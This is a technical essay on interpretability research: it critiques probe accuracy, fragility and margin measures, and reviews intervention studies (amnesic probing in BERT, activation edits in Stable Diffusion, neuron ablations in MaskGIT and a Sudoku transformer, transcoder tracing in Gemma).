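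Reblitz-Richardson describes fragility as sensitive to both margin and redundancy (many directions carrying the same attribute). Redundancy affects fragility only through the distance between the boundary and a sample. If the two differ by 1 in a single unit, the distance is 1, and if they differ by 1 in each of four units, it is √4 = 2. The test gives the same result for those four units as for a single unit that differs by 2, although deleting one unit would distinguish the two cases.

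A larger problem is that the noise has a fixed size, while the size of the activations may vary across layers and checkpoints. If training doubled every activation in a layer, every distance would double and so would the critical noise, even though the classes would overlap as much as before. The late layers may look robust partly because their activations are larger. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the activation scale is fixed within one layer at one checkpoint, but his main findings compare different layers and checkpoints. He acknowledges that he hasn't yet repeated the test with noise scaled to the typical size of each layer's activations.

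OLMo-3 7B supports only part of the pattern. Its late layers are again much more robust than its early ones, with critical noise of about 10 compared with 2. But average critical noise rises from 2.68 in the untrained model to 5.14 at step 353,000, then stays near 5.3 until step 1.4 million. Over most of training, fragility therefore changed about as little as accuracy, although an earlier rise and fall may have gone unnoticed because there were only five checkpoints.

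### Three fine-tuned models with the same accuracy

Reblitz-Richardson also trained the step-1,000 model for another 1,000 steps on each of three sets of text separately, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The sets were fables and fairy tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writings by Darwin as a non-moral control. Peak probe accuracy ended at 0.740 for the fables and fairy tales and 0.750 for the other two. Average critical noise ended at 7.38 for the fables and fairy tales, 5.63 for the repeated statements and 6.94 for Darwin. He concludes that the repeated statements made the representation more fragile without changing accuracy.

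The averages are less precise than they look. He reports reduced critical noise in 6 layers for the stories, 10 for the statements and 7 for Darwin. If each of those layers scored 3 and all the others 10, the averages would be 7.375, 5.625 and 6.9375, which match the published numbers after rounding. The difference between the statements and the control appears to come from three layers moving one step on a five-value scale. A layer moves a whole step when its accuracy under noise drops from just above 0.6 to just below it, and each text had only one run.

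The statements were also highly repetitive, unlike the other texts. The model's loss fell from 5.5 to 1.0 on the statements, but only from 5.0 to 4.4 on Darwin. Repeated statements with no moral content, such as facts about rocks, would show whether the moral content or the repetition mattered.

### A code model that saturates before the second checkpoint

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) found that probe accuracy stopped rising even earlier in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. The probes had to recognise whether a piece of Python was playing its grammatical role, for example by distinguishing "for" at the start of a loop from "for" inside a comment, a string or a name. Wilam tested each probe on code structures it was not trained on. The table gives medians over 164 such constructs for probes on the residual stream.

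| Training tokens | Probe accuracy | Probe margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0.653 | 3.2 |
| 4.19 billion | 0.998 | 13.8 |
| 84 billion | 0.999 | 16.5 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.999 | 14.8 |

Accuracy is already at its ceiling at the first trained checkpoint, which comes after 1,000 steps, or 0.2% of training. Any rise therefore happens within those 1,000 steps, but the checkpoints can't show when. Accuracy also reaches its ceiling by this checkpoint on a harder task, distinguishing "for" in a loop from "for" in a list comprehension (a compact expression that builds a list). Probes for this task score 0.68 to 0.75 on the untrained model and a median of 0.999 from the first trained checkpoint onwards.

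The margin keeps changing, and most constructs follow the same pattern. It rises between 4.19 and 84 billion tokens for 128 of the 164 constructs and falls by the end for 149 of them. Probes trained on shuffled labels have margins near zero throughout. But Wilam reports margins "in the probe's own units". If these are raw scores, w·h + b, a probe with larger weights would have a larger margin on the same activations. Part of the fall from 16.5 to 14.8 could then come from how the probe was fitted.

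A maximum accuracy of 0.999 over training would be correct for this model, and sampling noise would hardly inflate it. But it would not show whether the model learned the construct in the first 0.2% of training or near the end, or how far apart the classes were at the best checkpoint. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes decodable information from information that emerges from pre-training, which must be more decodable than in an untrained network of the same design. The rise from 0.653 to 0.999 is evidence of emergence in this sense, but only the sequence of checkpoints can show when it happened.

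The model also kept learning after the probes had saturated. A companion paper, *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026), tracked the model's prediction loss at places where Python's grammar decides what comes next, such as the colon after "for x in y". Between 4.19 and 84 billion tokens, the loss fell in 15 of 24 series of measurements, stayed flat in 6 and rose in 3.

### Do the alternatives measure the model?

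Wilam's alternative, the calibrated concept profile, compares average neuron activations instead of training a classifier. For each neuron (here a unit in the feed-forward networks), it takes the average activation when a construct is in its role, subtracts the average when the same token is out of its role, and divides by how much the neuron normally varies at that kind of position. The 5% of neurons with the largest values are the construct's carriers. Wilam generates all the test code twice with different surroundings and uses the disagreement between the two versions as a unit of noise. At a trained checkpoint, the carriers from the two versions overlap by 84%, while random sets would overlap by 5%.

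These profiles show changes that probe accuracy can't show once it reaches its ceiling. Among constructs Wilam examined more closely, median probe accuracy was 0.999 both at 84 billion tokens and at the end of training, but only 14% of the carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end. For all 169 constructs in the study, the set of carriers was still changing at the last checkpoint. A new probe at each checkpoint can learn whichever neurons are useful then, so its accuracy isn't affected when the neurons change.

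A profile still depends on the data. When Wilam changed the mix of surrounding code, the median profile moved 2.34 times as far as it did when the same mix was drawn again. The trend over training also depends on the unit. The raw size of the response fell for 148 of 169 constructs, but the standardised size rose for 144, because the neurons' normal variation shrank. The trend in fragility could reverse in the same way if the noise were scaled to the activations, so it would be safer to report fragility with and without that scaling.

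Another method compares checkpoints through learned features instead of neurons. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) uses sparse crosscoders, which extend sparse autoencoders to several checkpoints and align their features. The paper tracks when linguistic features appear, persist or disappear during training, and when individual features start to affect performance on a task. A crosscoder can find features that nobody has labelled, but it has to learn the right dictionary, and dictionary learning was the main weakness of the sparse autoencoders in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments.

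For a labelled attribute, a simple measure to report alongside accuracy is the distance between the class averages along the probe's direction, divided by the spread within each class. In the three-checkpoint example, this ratio is 6 at first, then 20, then 7. Doubling all the activations or the probe's weights would leave it unchanged. The ratio still depends on the sentences, so comparing two attributes requires datasets of similar difficulty, and comparing checkpoints requires using the same sentences throughout.

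## Tests of whether a model uses the attribute a probe decodes

A model doesn't necessarily use an attribute that a probe can decode. For example, CLIP's image embeddings contain colour-object pairings, but its caption matching hardly uses them. Probe accuracy can't show whether a model uses an attribute, because researchers fit the probe to labels without using the model's output.

Suppose a layer has one activation for colour and one for shape, and the next layer multiplies the colour activation by zero. A probe on the first layer would decode colour perfectly, yet changing the colour activation would not affect the model's output. This can easily happen in a transformer, because layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so information from the input can persist through many layers whether or not it affects the output.

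### Changing the activations

To test for use, researchers change the activations while the model runs:

1. Run the model on an input and record its output.
2. Run it again on the same input, but change the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Let the remaining layers process the changed activations, and compare the two outputs.
4. Repeat with a control change of similar size, such as one in a random direction.

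The change in step 2 usually takes one of three forms. Let ŵ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one. Removing the direction ŵ replaces h with h − (ŵ·h)ŵ, after which the probe gives every input the same score. Moving along the direction replaces h with h + aŵ, where a is large enough to change the probe's answer, for example from "red" to "blue". Ablation replaces the outputs of components, such as neurons or attention heads, with zero or with their averages over many inputs.

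Moving an activation along the probe's direction allows the most specific prediction. If a generator uses the direction for colour, moving the activation from red towards blue should turn a red triangle blue and leave it a triangle. With removal or ablation, the only prediction is that the model will get worse at something, which many kinds of damage could cause. If an intervention has no effect, the model may still use the attribute, because it may store a second copy in other directions or recompute it from other tokens.

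### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed the removal test for BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the attribute along another. They therefore fitted a linear probe, removed its directions, and repeated this on what remained until a new probe did at most one point better than always guessing the most frequent label. They then passed what remained of BERT's last-layer activations to the part of the model that predicts words.

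For the results in the table below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was 94% before any removal. Each token has 768 activations, and accuracies are percentages.

| Attribute | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
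| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detect phrase boundaries far more accurately than the 59% achieved by always guessing the same answer, but removing the boundary information does no harm. Across the six attributes, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from removal, though six attributes are too few to rule out a real relationship.

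The random control matters most for grammatical relations. Removing them leaves only 30 of the 768 directions, so removing random directions does nearly as much damage. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, as in its training, both kinds of removal cut accuracy from 57% to 4.7%, which is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The evidence is much stronger for coarse parts of speech. Removing them cut accuracy in the same task from 57% to 33%, while removing random directions cut it only to 55%. Most of the loss was on small grammatical words. Accuracy dropped from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns.

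Removing attributes from earlier layers also showed that the layer where a probe decodes an attribute best need not be the layer where the attribute matters most. For hidden words, removing coarse parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could decode these attributes accurately only towards the end of the network. Removing phrase boundaries had some effect in the middle layers, so the table's finding of no effect applies only to the last layer.

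Later layers can also compensate when an attribute is removed from an earlier one. Using unmasked input, Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from each of the first seven layers in turn, and probes on subsequent layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form, or later layers may have recomputed it.

A common objection is that removing one attribute can damage others. Suppose colour has strength c and adds c(1, 0) to the activations, while shape has strength s and adds s(0.6, 0.8). The activations are then

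h = (c + 0.6s, 0.8s)

and the model uses only the second one, which depends on shape alone. A colour probe that ignores shape has to point along (0.8, −0.6). Removing that direction changes the second activation from 0.8s to 0.8s + 0.48c. Colour now disturbs the model's reading of shape, and we would wrongly conclude from the changed output that the model had used colour all along. Removing (1, 0), the direction that colour itself adds, would have left the second activation unchanged.

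Elazar and colleagues tried to detect such damage by giving the model the true labels of the removed attribute and retraining its word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% for coarse parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed something else. The control can still miss damage of the kind in the example. Given the colour label, a retrained layer could subtract 0.48c and recover fully, although the original model never used colour. The researchers acknowledge that their method can remove features that merely correlate with the attribute and advise caution about causal conclusions.

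### Moving an object in Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, extended activation edits to image diffusion. They studied Stable Diffusion v1, a text-to-image model that works on a compressed version of the image and was trained without depth information. They tested whether it still represents which parts of a scene are in the foreground and how far away each part is, and whether it uses this information to generate the image.

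Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images in 15 denoising steps each and kept 617 after removing unsuitable ones. For labels, they used two existing vision models, TRACER to mark the foreground and MiDaS to estimate depth. They then fitted linear probes to the model's 16 self-attention layers at every step, using 246 images for training and 371 for testing. The probes made a prediction for each location in the image, so they didn't have to average over locations.

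Foreground predictions are scored with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between two areas divided by the sum of their sizes. It is 1 for identical areas and 0 for areas that don't overlap. Probes on the layers in the second half of the network averaged 0.84 at step 5 and 0.85 at step 15. The best score on a network with random weights was 0.30. This comparison is cautious because it uses the random network's maximum but the trained network's average. Probes could also decode depth by step 5, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. MiDaS could not recover depth from the partly denoised picture until step 11.

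To test whether the model used the foreground representation, they moved it:

1. Shift the foreground area by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically in the 512-by-512 image.
2. Restart generation with the same prompt and the same initial noise.
3. During the first five steps, adjust the activations in the second half of the network until the probes predict the shifted area.
4. Let the model finish the image, and use TRACER to find the foreground in it.

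Five shifts per test image gave 1,855 edits. The median Dice coefficient between the requested area and the new foreground was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original image's foreground. The baseline is well above zero because a shifted object still overlaps its old position. For example, a square 300 pixels wide that moves 100 pixels across and 100 down has a Dice coefficient of 0.44 with its old position. A similar experiment shifted the whole depth map, and the median error relative to the requested map fell from 1.02 to 0.63.

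This is stronger evidence of use than a drop in accuracy, because random damage would be unlikely to put an object where the researchers wanted it. But changes along the probe's direction may not have caused the result alone. The gradient of a two-class linear probe points along that direction, but the optimiser they used, Adam, rescales each activation's change separately, so the edits also moved the activations in other directions. Chen and colleagues measured only position and depth. To show that a model uses a separate code for colour, an experimenter would have to check that the edit changes an object's colour but not its shape.

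Edits in the later steps could not effectively move the object, even though the probes were slightly more accurate there. A researcher who picked the step with the highest probe accuracy would have edited the activations too late and might have concluded that the model did not use them.

### Colour and shape neurons in MaskGIT

Later work on image generators has tested whether an intervention affects one attribute but not another. Farid and colleagues ablated neurons in MaskGIT, trained with and without the JEPA loss, which teaches the generator to predict its own hidden states. They found the neurons by ablation too, rather than with a linear probe. According to their appendix, they set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much a classifier's score for the requested composition changed. The 10% of neurons with the largest effect formed that composition's circuit. They then compared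 the circuits of compositions that differ only in colour to find the colour neurons, and did the same for shape.

Finally, they set all the colour neurons or all the shape neurons to zero during generation. The table shows the resulting drop in level-2 accuracy, in percentage points, as measured by output probes.

| Generator | Compositions differing in | Colour neurons off | Shape neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
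| With JEPA loss | colour | 38 | 6 |
| With JEPA loss | shape | 5 | 41 |
| Without JEPA loss | colour | 18 | 14 |
| Without JEPA loss | shape | 15 | 17 |

With the JEPA loss, switching off the colour neurons lowers accuracy on the colour pairs much more than on the shape pairs, and switching off the shape neurons does the reverse. Accuracy on the shape pairs falls only 5 points without the colour neurons but could have fallen at least 41, so the small drops are not just a sign that accuracy was already too low to fall further. The generator therefore seems to rely on partly separate neurons for the two attributes.

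Without the JEPA loss, every drop is between 14 and 18 points. Farid and colleagues interpret this as a sign that both attributes depend on the same neurons, but general damage to the generator could also cause this pattern. Switching off an equal number of random neurons would help distinguish these explanations.

The table also lacks the accuracies before ablation, which makes the second generator's results hard to interpret. In another of the paper's experiments, MaskGIT without the JEPA loss scored only 0.7% on the small blue triangle, which is too low to fall by 18 points. The ablation must have used different data, a different checkpoint or a different score.

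### Rows, columns and boxes in a Sudoku model

The attribute that a model uses may not be the one a researcher would think of first. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an 8-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. They then fitted probes to its activations at the token that marks the end of the clues, testing three ways to describe the same board:

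| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The digit in a cell | 81 | 0.8 |
| Whether a digit is still allowed in a cell | 729 | 1.0 |
| Whether a digit is already in a row, column or box | 243 | 1.0 |

The last two accuracies are joint, so the probes had to be right about all nine digits at once for a cell, and about all 27 rows, columns and boxes at once for a digit. If the probes had used only the first description, the board would have looked poorly encoded, as it did in OthelloGPT when probes used the labels black and white.

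The rules of Sudoku explain much of the difference. Let r, c and b be 1 if a digit is in a cell's row, column or box, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The digit is allowed in an empty cell only when r + c + b = 0, so a linear probe can add the three values and place its threshold at ½. Finding the digit in a filled cell is harder. That digit has r = c = b = 1, but so does any other digit that appears in the cell's row, column and box. No probe could always distinguish the two digits using only these values. The probes also read only one token, so the model could still find a cell's digit in the token for the original clue.

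The probe directions support this account. If the direction for "allowed in this cell" is the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, for the row, the column and the box, then the probes for two cells that share only a row should have a cosine similarity of 1/3. For two cells that share a row and a box, it should be 2/3. Kniazev and Fijalkow compared probes for the same digit and measured averages of about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to zero for cells that share no row, column or box.

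Accuracy was misleading again for the same probes later in the solution. Exact-match accuracy fell towards zero as the board filled up, but the AUC in the middle layers stayed at 1.0, so the probes still ranked the cases perfectly. Only their thresholds were wrong, because the probes had learned them from boards with few digits.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards and the next move in each solution, which places a digit in a cell. They set the activations along three probe directions to their values after the move, when the digit is already in the cell's row, column and box. The model should then stop predicting that digit for the cell. At the layer with the largest effect, the score for the move fell by about 25 from an average of 16.8, and the model's first choice changed in 99.7% of cases. About 73% of the new first choices were legal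 moves on the original board, so the edit didn't just make the model's output random.

The edit also worked at the earliest layer tested, where it lowered the score by 14 and changed the first choice in 98.7% of cases. It arguably shouldn't have, because Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude from other tests that the early layers don't yet contain this representation of the board. One possible reason is that the replacement values come from the token for the new move, which names the row, column and digit, so the edit may insert information about that token as well as about the board. Testing shifts of equal size in random directions, or along the directions for a different digit, would show how specific the effect is.

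Their ablations have better controls. They replaced each of three attention heads' outputs with its average, one head at a time. Each head seemed to suppress illegal digits in one part of the board, such as the central box. Ablating the head raised the scores of illegal moves in that part by 0.9 to 1.7, while those in a comparable part fell slightly.

They also found 91 neurons in the last layer that become active when only one digit is possible in a particular cell. On boards with two such cells, they switched off the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The correct digit's score in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the score for the other cell rose by 0.7. Both cells were on the same board in the same run, so general damage to the model can't explain the result.

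### Tracing where a probe's score comes from

An edit shows what happens after the model forms a representation, but not how the model forms it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trace a probe's score back to earlier parts of a language model. They replace the model's feed-forward networks with transcoders, which reproduce the networks' output as a sum of a few active features. Feature i has a strength fᵢ and adds fᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, where dᵢ is its direction. If the probe's direction is θ, the feature contributes

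fᵢ(θ·dᵢ)

to the probe's score. A feature with strength 3 and θ·dᵢ = 2 therefore adds 6. Continuing backwards to the features that activated this one produces a graph of the computation behind the score. Researchers usually build such graphs to explain why a model chose a particular next word.

Palit and colleagues built both kinds of graph for the same prompts. They then removed the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the next word's graph, or in both. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

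| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next word's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the probe's score can fall by more than half without changing the next word. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model represents concepts and chooses words through separate mechanisms. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because the features in the second row were selected as ones that the tracing method did not link to the next word. If the method works, removing them should have little effect on that word. The features in both graphs affect the probe's score and the next word, so the two mechanisms overlap. A concept could also influence the text several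 words later, or change the probabilities without changing the most likely word. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features lowered the toxicity score but left the truthfulness score almost unchanged.

The shape of the graphs also predicted a probe's accuracy at a given layer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. That figure may be too high, because the split between training and test data kept each combination of concept and layer together but could separate neighbouring layers. In the examples Palit and colleagues show, graphs from neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features from the middle of the network onwards, so the predictor may have been trained on near-copies of its test cases.

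Tracing is perhaps most useful for finding out what a probe has learned to detect. The toxicity probe relied heavily on two features in the first layer, one for insults about intelligence and one for swear words and slurs. The most informative feature for sentiment was almost equally active in positive and negative film reviews, so it probably indicated the type of text. In the data for the reasoning probe, one feature appeared for 71 prompts that required reasoning and none that required only recall. But it responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may have detected the questions' wording, which an accuracy score alone would not have revealed.
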